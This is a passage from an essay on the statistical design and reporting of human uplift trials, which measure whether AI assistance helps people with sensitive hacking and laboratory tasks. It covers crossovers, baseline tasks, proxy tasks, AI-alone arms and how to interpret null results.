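| Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 (80%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Chemical analysis confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The lead of two people at the first attempt shrank to one after the second. With groups this small, a gap of two or more in either direction would appear about half the time even if AI made no difference. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to word another prompt, so the control group had the internet plus a tutor. That may have narrowed the gap, particularly on the second attempt. (The text of the paper mentions only one extra finisher in the control group on the second attempt, but its table shows two, which agrees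 with the 60%.)

Day two was the main obstacle. Only four of the ten participants reached day three on the first attempt. Everyone who reached it passed, but the pilot shows very little about how the other six would have done.

Dependent stages can also mislead, because AI changes who reaches the later ones. Suppose each group has 50 strong and 50 weak participants. All the strong participants pass stage one, as do 20% of the weak ones without AI and 80% with it. AI makes no difference on stage two, which 60% of strong and 20% of weak participants pass. In the control group, 60 people reach stage two and 32 pass (53%). In the AI group, 90 reach it and 38 pass (42%). AI appears to do harm on stage two only because it helped more weak participants get there. If everyone attempted stage two, both groups would have a pass rate of 40%.

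Segmentation is one of five properties that the Los Alamos researchers want in a task. Safety comes first, so the task should involve no hazardous material, and no likely mistake should create any. The task should also be "resolving", meaning that few or no people in the control group can finish it. It should be representative of what an attacker would do, including the equipment. (In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could process images and speech gave volunteers instructions to press red buttons that didn't exist.) Finally, the outcomes should be objective, such as an instrument reading instead of an observer's opinion that the yield was high.

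The second property needs a qualification, because a task that nobody can finish even with AI has a floor effect. The Los Alamos researchers' task was too easy by their own standard, although the expert help makes that hard to judge. They suggest making such a task harder with time limits, missing supplies or mislabelled samples. But each obstacle changes what the trial measures. If AI is good at spotting mislabelled samples, for example, the trial will show uplift that has little to do with the original task.

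Segments take staff time to prepare, because someone has to create a correct starting point for each stage and make sure it doesn't give away an earlier answer. Segment results also can't show how many people would complete the whole task. If half of all participants pass each of three stages, the share who could do all three might be 12.5% if success on each stage is independent of the others, or 50% if the same people always succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which partly separated its tasks and scored progress step by step, warns against concluding that its participants could have completed a whole project.

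Once the stages are independent, a team can run a rough crossover within a single task. Half the participants use AI on stages one and three, and the other half on stages two and four. The stages don't need to be equally hard, because half the participants use AI on each. Carryover is still a problem, so the team should try this only if each stage needs different skills.

### A harmless baseline task

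A trial that assigns each person to only one condition can still account for differences in ability. Before assigning anyone, the team gives every volunteer a short, harmless task to do without AI. In a hacking trial this might be a programming puzzle, and in a laboratory trial an exercise in measuring coloured water. The analysis then adjusts for these baseline scores, as METR's first trial adjusted for developers' forecasts.

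If the baseline score has a correlation of ρ with the outcome, the trial needs 1 − ρ² times as many participants as it would without the score. With a correlation of 0.6, a trial that needed 200 people now needs 128. Each participant does the risky task in only one condition, so the team doesn't need a second risky task, and nothing can carry over from an attempt with AI to a later one without it.

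Some researchers subtract the baseline score from the outcome instead, which is less efficient. The table assumes that both scores have the same spread.

| Correlation with the outcome | Participants needed if the model includes the baseline | Participants needed if the analyst subtracts it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% fewer | 40% more |
| 0.5 | 25% fewer | No change |
| 0.6 | 36% fewer | 20% fewer |
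| 0.8 | 64% fewer | 60% fewer |

A baseline task is more worthwhile when the risky task is long. Suppose the baseline takes half an hour and reduces the number of participants needed from 200 to 128. If the risky task takes one hour, participants spend a total of 192 hours in the trial instead of 200, so the team saves almost nothing except recruitment. If the risky task takes 156 hours, as in the eight-week laboratory trial, the baseline adds 64 hours in total but saves more than 11,000.

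A baseline with a correlation of 0.6 may be hard to find. In the laboratory trial, nonverbal reasoning predicted success at cell culture in the internet-only group (odds ratio 1.95, interval 1.11 to 3.44). Prior biology experience did not, perhaps because the trial admitted only people who had very little. A baseline that resembles the main task should do better than a general test. A team can also learn more from the same half hour by recording speed as well as accuracy. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), everyone first solves logic puzzles without AI, and a statistical model estimates each person's starting ability from both speed and accuracy.

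A yes-or-no outcome that few people achieve can eliminate most of the saving. If the baseline correlates at 0.6 with people's underlying performance but only 6% succeed, it correlates at only about 0.3 with success, and the saving is about 9%. Counting completed stages instead preserves more of the saving. Most of the saving can also disappear if AI brings everyone to the same level. If the correlation is 0.6 without AI and zero with it, the saving is again only about 9%.

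### Matching people instead of tasks

The team can also use baseline scores to decide who gets AI. It ranks the volunteers by score, groups them into pairs of neighbors, and tosses a coin to decide which person in each pair gets AI. Two people of equal ability then replace two tasks of equal difficulty. If partners have the same score and the score has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, their results have a correlation of 0.6² = 0.36, and the trial needs 36% fewer people. Adjusting for the scores gives the same reduction, and a team that does both doesn't get it twice.

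Matching is most useful in small trials, where a random split often produces unequal groups. If five of ten volunteers are strong and the team splits the ten at random into two groups of five, at least four of the strong ones will land in the same group about 21% of the time. Pairing volunteers by score makes this very unlikely, provided that the score identifies the strong ones.

Stratifying is a looser version, in which the team sorts people into a few bands and randomises within each. Practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested stratifying by previous AI experience, or giving everyone some training first. The eight-week laboratory trial gave all participants four hours of AI training but stratified only by morning or afternoon session, to ensure enough bench space. It collected baseline surveys in the fifth session, too late to use for assignment.

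Bands based on self-reported skill may not be much use. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* (2026) warns that self-reported hacking skill can be unreliable, and that rigorous skills tests take a lot of resources. A short test is probably the best compromise, and it can double as the baseline task.

When one partner drops out, an analysis of pairs loses both. It is safer to use the pairs for assignment and then fit a model that includes the baseline score, which keeps the partner who stayed.

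### A crossover on proxies and a small trial on the sensitive task

If a team can build several harmless tasks that resemble the sensitive one, it can run a well-powered crossover on those and a small parallel trial on the sensitive task, then combine the results. The combined result depends heavily on how similar the effect of AI is on the two kinds of task, so the team should state the similarity it assumes as a number.

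Suppose the crossover on the proxy task gives a time ratio of 0.80, with a standard error of 0.095 on the log scale. The parallel trial on the sensitive task has only ten people in each condition and gives a ratio of 0.60, with a standard error of 0.27. Let τ be the standard deviation of the difference between the two true effects, also on the log scale. With τ = 0.2, the effects will usually be within a factor of 1.22 of each other, and with τ = 0.5, within a factor of 1.65. The combined estimate weights each result by the inverse of its variance, after adding τ² to the variance of the crossover result.

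| Assumption | Estimated ratio for the sensitive task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The effects are identical (τ = 0) | 0.78 | 0.65 to 0.92 |
| The effects are similar (τ = 0.2) | 0.71 | 0.51 to 0.99 |
| The effects are loosely related (τ = 0.5) | 0.64 | 0.40 to 1.02 |
| The proxies show nothing about the sensitive task | 0.60 | 0.36 to 1.02 |

If the effects are only loosely related, the crossover adds almost nothing, however many people take part in it.

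Choosing τ is the hard part. If the team has several proxies, it can see how much the effect of AI varies among them, and τ should be at least that large. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommended asking domain experts and decision-makers before the trial how good a proxy is, and recording what they think each possible result would imply. That at least stops people from seeing a result they dislike and then deciding that the proxy was unrealistic. Other interviewees wanted organisations to build shared libraries of tasks, which would spread the work of testing proxies against each other.

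Vaccaro and colleagues sketch a more formal method. They describe each task with 18 numbers, covering features such as complexity and required expertise, and use them to calculate how similar a proxy is to its target. In their worked example, a biological proxy with a similarity of 0.78 has an 88% chance of being valid. They invented these figures to illustrate the method, so the figures are not a basis for real decisions. By the same formula, a proxy with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of being valid. The bar for validity is also low. It requires a correlation of only 0.25 between uplift on the proxies and uplift on the targets, which would explain about 6% of the variation.

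A proxy task is also likely to overstate uplift if the model has safeguards, because the model will help freely with a harmless task but may refuse the sensitive one. Even without refusals, AI's usefulness can vary within one workflow. In the laboratory trial, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but the models often made mistakes in the design work for one of the harder tasks. A crossover on tasks resembling cell culture would have been a poor guide to the rest of the workflow.

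### An AI-alone arm

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people without AI, AI without people, and people with AI. Their uplift ratio is the result for people with AI divided by the result for people without it. Their synergy ratio divides the result for people with AI by the better of the other two results, so it exceeds 1 only if people and AI together do better than either does alone. These invented success rates illustrate what the AI-only arm adds.

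| People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Uplift ratio | Synergy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 70% | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 70% | 45% | 2.25 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 45% | 2.25 | 2.25 |

In the first row, people may only be passing on the AI's work. The other two rows have the same uplift as each other, but in the second, people get much less out of the model than it can do, so uplift could rise to 3.5 without a new model if users learn to rely on it. METR (2026) makes a related point about the eight-week laboratory trial, which measured a combination of what the models could do and how well novices used them. In the third row, people with the model already do better than the model alone.

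Riedl and Weidmann call their gains of 29 and 23 points "synergy", but they compared people with AI to people alone, so the gains are uplift in Vaccaro and colleagues' sense.

A synergy ratio above 1 is weaker evidence of real collaboration than it looks. If people and the AI each solve 20% of items, someone who sees both answers and always recognises the right one would solve 40% if the two never succeed on the same item, or 36% if their successes are independent, without any exchange of ideas. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that comparing people with and without AI can't show whether the human and AI contributions add up, replace each other or produce something new. It proposes testing items that neither can solve alone. If people with AI solve some of those, the combination must have contributed something.

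That test requires a team to know what the AI can't do, and finding out takes many runs. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 26% per run, and fifty with a rate of about 6%. A participant may also ask the same question many times. At a success rate of 5% per try, twenty tries have a 64% chance of at least one right answer. The AI-alone arm should therefore get as many tries as a persistent user would make.

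For hacking challenges this arm is cheap, as Sperisen and colleagues showed, and running it before recruiting lets a team redesign its trial if the AI can already solve everything. For written exercises, graders can mark the AI's plans together with the participants' plans, without knowing which are which. Laboratory work is harder because a chatbot can't do the physical steps. A team could instead have an experienced technician follow the AI's instructions exactly on the harmless proxy, which would show whether the instructions work when the person carrying them out makes few mistakes.

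### How much mismatch would overturn the result

Sometimes a team can't swap tasks between conditions. For instance, its safety rules might allow an unrestricted model on only one version of an exercise, while its only results without AI come from another version. The comparison then mixes the effect of AI with the difference in difficulty, and adding participants won't separate the two. The team can still report how large the difference in difficulty would have to be to change its conclusion.

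Suppose people with AI take 0.70 times as long as people without it, but on a different task. Let D be the time the AI group's task would take without AI, divided by the time the other task takes. Then

true ratio = 0.70 / D.

If either task could be up to 1.5 times as long as the other, D lies between 1/1.5 and 1.5. The true ratio therefore lies between 0.70/1.5 = 0.47 and 0.70 × 1.5 = 1.05, so AI might cut the time by about half or lengthen it by 5%. If the mismatch could exceed a factor of 1/0.70 = 1.43, the trial cannot establish that AI saves time.

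This does not account for chance variation in the estimate. If the 95% interval around 0.70 runs from 0.55 to 0.89, a mismatch of 1.12 (1/0.89) would bring the upper end to 1. If the mismatch could be as large as 1.5 in either direction, the interval widens to roughly 0.4 to 1.3.

A break-even factor of 1.43 isn't reassuring, because the two programs that Basha and colleagues tried to match differed by more than that, and a pilot with ten people per task can't rule out such a gap. Gaps in success rates can be even larger. Planners expected two laboratory tasks to be about equally hard without AI, but the odds of success differed by a factor of 5.6, so an odds ratio of 5 between two such tasks would not establish that AI helped.

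*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* requires sensitivity analyses, which show how a result changes under different assumptions, and this calculation is one of the simplest. Researchers should fix the plausible range for D before they see the results. Otherwise, they could choose a range that stops at 1.4 after learning that the finding fails at 1.43. They should also report the break-even factor, so that readers can judge for themselves whether the tasks differ that much. The calculation accounts only for unequal difficulty. If AI helps more with one task than the other, the corrected ratio applies only to the task that people did with AI.

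### Choosing a design for three common cases

Most of the design depends on how long the task is and whether the AI can do it alone. A two-hour hacking challenge is short enough to repeat, so a crossover using a pool of challenges is usually possible unless the AI already solves them all. A written planning exercise is also short enough, but people can reuse what they learned from the AI in a second plan, and graders may not be able to mark two different plans on the same scale. For planning exercises, it is therefore safer to assign each person to one condition and use a harmless planning exercise as the baseline.

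Laboratory work lasting weeks leaves the fewest options. METR reports that the eight-week trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while four new frontier models came out during the trial. Most of the costs were fixed, so a team that uses the baseline to recruit 36% fewer participants will save much less than 36% of the money. It would do better to keep all its participants and make the interval about 20% narrower. METR also suggests testing several models in one trial, because adding a model is easy once the participants are there. But splitting the same people into more groups makes each comparison less precise, so this works best when the team can recruit more people.

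| | Two-hour hacking challenge | Written planning exercise | Laboratory task lasting weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before recruiting | Run the AI alone many times, on a fresh system each time | Have the AI write plans alone, for graders to mark with the rest | Pilot every stage with and without AI to look for floor effects |
| Main design | Crossover over about ten challenges; if the AI solves nearly all of them, build harder ones | Parallel trial | Parallel trial, with stages that everyone can attempt |
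| Differences between people | Each person's own results, with a short skills test for stratifying | Harmless planning exercise as a baseline | Short bench test as a baseline, used to pair people before assignment |
| Main outcome | Challenges solved, or time if nearly everyone finishes | Score from graders who don't know who used AI | Stages completed, with success at the whole task reported separately |
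| Link to the real risk | Include challenges that resemble the bottlenecks in an attack | Add a crossover on harmless plans only if the team can defend a value of τ | Ask experts to judge the proxy before the trial starts |
| Likeliest failure | People can solve separate challenges but not combine them | A good plan from someone who couldn't carry it out | Too few people finish to show an effect on the whole task |

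## Judging and reporting the result

With any of these designs, a trial of a risky task will usually produce an estimate with a wide interval around it. A company deciding whether to buy a coding assistant mostly needs the estimate, because it can cancel the subscription if the tool disappoints. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs the upper end of the interval, which shows how large the effect could plausibly be. Underestimating the effect could be disastrous, and nobody can recall a model once its weights (the numbers that make it work) are public.

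### Two true statements about one trial

Suppose that in a trial, people with AI are 1.2 times as likely to complete a proxy task as people without it, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 2.1. The interval includes 1, so the effect isn't statistically significant, and the developer can truthfully report "no significant uplift". But the interval also includes 2, so the trial hasn't ruled out that AI doubles the success rate.

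| Claim | What the trial shows |
|---|---|
| AI makes no difference | Possible, but not established |
| AI raises the success rate | More likely than not, but not established |
| AI doubles the success rate | Unlikely, but not excluded |
| AI triples the success rate | Excluded |

If all effects had seemed equally likely on the log scale before the trial, its result would imply a 74% chance that AI helps at all and a 3% chance that it at least doubles the success rate.

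Whether the trial excludes a doubling also depends on the confidence level. A 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A team that accepts a 5% chance of error at the upper end would use a 90% interval, whose upper limit here is 1.9, and could report excluding a doubling. Either level is defensible, but the team has to choose before it sees the data.

The trial would need more participants to exclude a doubling more firmly. An 80% chance that the 95% interval stops below 2 would require about 2.4 times as many participants if the true ratio is 1.2, and about 1.3 times as many if AI has no effect.

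Researchers should also convert the upper limit into a number of additional successes. A ratio of 2.1 means 11 more successes per thousand attempts if 1% succeed without AI, and 440 more if 40% do.

A rule that restricts a model only after a significant result favours small trials, because they seldom find one. Restricting a model unless the trial excludes a doubling would block almost anything tested on ten volunteers, because the upper limit from such a small trial depends more on its size than on the model's abilities. It is better to treat such a trial as uninformative and rely on other evidence, such as runs of the AI alone.

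The rule for "material" uplift that Gupta and colleagues used at Amazon, which requires at least 10% of the scale in both comparisons, is of the first kind. If a model's true uplift on some measure were exactly 10% in both comparisons, each estimate would fall below the minimum about half the time. If the comparisons were independent, the model would meet the minimum in both only about a quarter of the time, however many people took part. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence that uplift is below 10%. The same caution applies to Amazon's retest, which found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds after the company added safeguards.

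Careful researchers can also overstate a null result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* concludes that AI "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures, although the interval for its main outcome reached 2.62. It would be more accurate to say that the trial didn't show a substantial increase. (The paper does warn elsewhere that so few successes limit what the trial can show, and that its results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.)

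The trial's cell culture results show why a decision shouldn't depend on whether a result crosses a significance threshold. Among all 153 participants, 69% of those with AI and 55% of those without it succeeded (p = 0.059). Among the 128 who met the attendance requirement, the figures were 80% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Leaving out 25 people brought the p-value below 0.05 but only raised the risk ratio from 1.25 to 1.28. The researchers rightly used all 153 participants for their main analysis, since removing people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable.

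### Which way each flaw pushes

A confidence interval accounts only for chance. Flaws in a trial can shift the whole interval, and recruiting more people doesn't shift it back.

| Flaw | Effect on measured uplift | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People keep what they learned from AI in a crossover | Down | Their later results without AI improve |
| Control participants secretly use AI | Down | The control group gets some of the benefit |
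| The model refuses requests | Down | Some users could get round the refusals |
| Novices have no training in using AI | Down | A skilled user would get more help |
| Everyone works without AI first | Usually up | Practice improves the results with AI, though tiredness can worsen them |
| Floor effect | Difference down, ratio unreliable | Hardly anyone succeeds in either condition |
| People drop out of the no-AI condition | Up or down | It depends on who leaves and how the analyst counts them |
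| Control participants lose heart | Up | They make less effort than they would have otherwise |
| Control participants try to beat the AI group | Down | They make more effort than they would have otherwise |
| The AI group also gets better software or extra training | Up | The trial credits AI with the other help |

Model refusals and participants' lack of training are flaws only if the team wants to know how much a determined, skilled user could gain. If the team is studying ordinary users of a released product, both are part of the effect it wants to measure. The eight-week laboratory trial was closer to a test of determined, skilled users, since its models ran without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) and every participant had four hours of AI training.

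Drop-out is the easiest of these to get wrong. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes a trial in which the control participants who struggle most leave. According to the paper, this inflates the apparent effect of AI, but it actually makes the effect look smaller, because the control participants who remain are more skilled.

For example, suppose a control group has 50 strong members, of whom 60% would succeed, and 50 weak ones, of whom 20% would. The control success rate is 40%, and if 60% of the AI group succeed, the true gain is 20 percentage points. Now suppose 25 of the weak control members drop out. Excluding them raises the control rate to 47% and shrinks the gain to 13 points. Counting them as failures lowers the control rate to 35% and increases the gain to 25 points. A report should give both figures. Counting dropouts as failures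 makes sense if they gave up because they were stuck, as an attacker might, but not if they left for an unrelated reason, such as a holiday.

People who never sign up cause a similar problem, which is partly why METR (2026) distrusts the results of its repeat study.

Secret AI use in the control group makes the measured gain smaller. If 10% of the group get the full benefit of AI, a true gain of 20 points appears as 18. If 35% do, it appears as 13. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% broke the rules. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 control participants reported occasional AI use, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions, though others may have used AI without reporting it.

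Most of the flaws in the table push measured uplift down, so a null result from a flawed trial is usually weaker evidence of safety than its interval suggests. But judging the overall bias requires estimating the size of each flaw's effect, not just counting the flaws in each direction. For example, the fixed order in Meta's hacking study could by itself explain all of the novices' gain.

### Describing behaviour or testing hypotheses

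Researchers disagree about whether small trials should test for uplift at all. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports the Los Alamos pilot, argues that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies" because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is too hard to measure. It proposes instead keeping a detailed record of how AI changes what people do, including the number and type of mistakes at each stage, and giving observations of how people use the AI as much weight as success rates.

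*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adapts the standards of clinical trials and other experimental fields. Its 33 guidelines include publishing the study plan before collecting data (preregistration), naming one main outcome, calculating how many participants are needed, and accounting for everyone who drops out. For new claims about AI's effects, the recommended threshold is a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05.

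With five people per group, the Los Alamos researchers were right not to rely on a significance test. Even if everyone with AI had succeeded and nobody without it had, the p-value would have been 0.008, which still misses the stricter threshold. They learned more by watching the participants. Some found that ChatGPT o1's long answers slowed them down. Others had been confused when an earlier version gave wrong instructions for laboratory equipment. Their confusion, which a success rate wouldn't have shown, suggested a possible safeguard, which is for models to refuse to explain how to operate specific machines.

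Their general case against testing is weaker. Differences between people are a reason to randomise and calculate intervals rather than abandon these methods. An observer who sees AI confuse a volunteer can't tell whether a search engine would have confused the same person more. Finding out requires a large enough control group. Researchers who decide afterwards which observations matter can also easily find what they expected.

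The Los Alamos researchers also say that regulators and designers don't currently need a single go/no-go answer from uplift studies. Gupta and colleagues report that the findings of Amazon's study informed decisions about safeguards and deployment, which is close to a go/no-go use.

The stricter threshold also makes a trial more likely to miss a real effect. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4, a parallel trial needs about 200 people at the usual threshold and 330 at the stricter one. With 110 people, the median in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, the chance falls to about 55% at the usual threshold and 24% at the stricter one. That risk may be acceptable when the goal is to avoid false claims that AI makes workers more productive, but in a trial of a dangerous task, missing a real effect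 is usually the worse error.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. The guidelines treat p-values as a matter of degree, recommend intervals, and caution that a non-significant result doesn't imply no effect. They also recommend interviews, chat logs and screen recordings. The Los Alamos researchers say that larger studies are better, other things being equal.

They differ more on what a small team should do. The paper behind the guidelines expresses scepticism about partial adoption because the guidelines depend on each other. That seems too demanding. Testing whether AI helps one group more than another takes about four times as many people, by the guidelines' estimate, but publishing a plan takes little time and reporting raw counts with an interval takes almost none. A team with ten volunteers can do both, describe carefully how people used the AI, and make no claim about statistical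 significance.

A published plan is especially useful when a trial does not go as expected. In the laboratory trial, the researchers relaxed the criterion for success on one task after the trial had ended. They did so before learning who had used AI, and they reported the change, which makes it less suspicious than it would normally be. They also labelled their pooled analysis as unplanned.

### What a crossover report needs

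Success rates alone don't give readers enough information to judge a crossover. In the programming example, 30 of 40 volunteers succeeded with AI and 24 of 40 without it. If these are the same forty people, many combinations of individual results would produce those totals. Here are two of them:

| Volunteers who succeeded | Possibility 1 | Possibility 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both times | 20 | 24 |
| Only with AI | 10 | 6 |
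| Only without AI | 4 | 0 |
| Neither time | 6 | 10 |

A paired test gives a p-value of 0.18 for the first and 0.03 for the second. Dwan and colleagues recommend publishing a table of this kind for yes-or-no outcomes. They also ask for an effect estimate that compares each person with themselves, and for the number of people who started, finished and left each period in each sequence, with reasons for leaving. Reporting results for each condition in each period is also useful because it lets readers look at the first period alone.

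Drug trials have no tasks to match, so an uplift report needs more than the medical checklist. The report should describe how the team matched the tasks and how large a difference between them the pilot could have missed. It should give results for each task, to show whether one had a floor effect or AI seemed to help with only one. It should also describe how the analyst handled unfinished work and whether the team set that rule in advance.

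*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a reporting standard for dangerous-capability tests. It sets out 28 criteria for describing chemical and biological benchmarks in the reports that accompany new models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent model reports with the standard. STREAM assesses how clearly a company describes a test, not how good the test is. Its criteria don't cover uplift trials, but an appendix offers provisional advice on reporting them, based on interviews with people who have run such trials.

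| A crossover report should give | What STREAM's appendix asks for | What may have to stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences, with numbers assigned, finishing and analysed | Nothing specific; it points to clinical-trial guidelines | Nothing |
| How the team matched the tasks, and what the pilot could have detected | How the team chose and designed the task, and whether it consulted experts | The content of the tasks |
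| Results by period and by task, with paired results | What the study had the power to show | Which steps AI helped with most |
| Treatment of unfinished work and drop-outs | Nothing specific; it points to clinical-trial guidelines | Nothing |
| What the control group could use, and any rule-breaking | Steps taken against rule-breaking, and notable cases | Nothing |
| Participants' background, AI experience and training | The same, and how the team recruited them | Anything that identifies a person |
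| Model versions, dates of any changes, safeguards and refusals | Models, safeguards and any added tools | Ways of getting round the safeguards |

Some of STREAM's criteria for benchmarks would also improve an uplift report. Under these criteria, a report should state which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether the company decided this in advance. It should also state how long staff had to consider the results before release and whether anyone disagreed about what they meant. A company makes little use of a trial if it publishes a careful interval but gives its staff only one afternoon to interpret it.

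A team can report its results without revealing what the tasks involved. It can call them tasks A and B and publish how many people completed each one, with and without AI. McCaslin and colleagues recommend sharing details that are too sensitive to publish with an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and including a statement from that party in the public report.

For a crossover, the third party should confirm in its statement that the reviewers saw both tasks and the pilot data, that solving one task doesn't reveal how to solve the other, and that the published analysis follows the original plan. A general statement that it has reviewed the trial would tell readers little. If the reviewers think that one task was much harder than the other, or that AI helped with only one of them, they can say so without describing either task.
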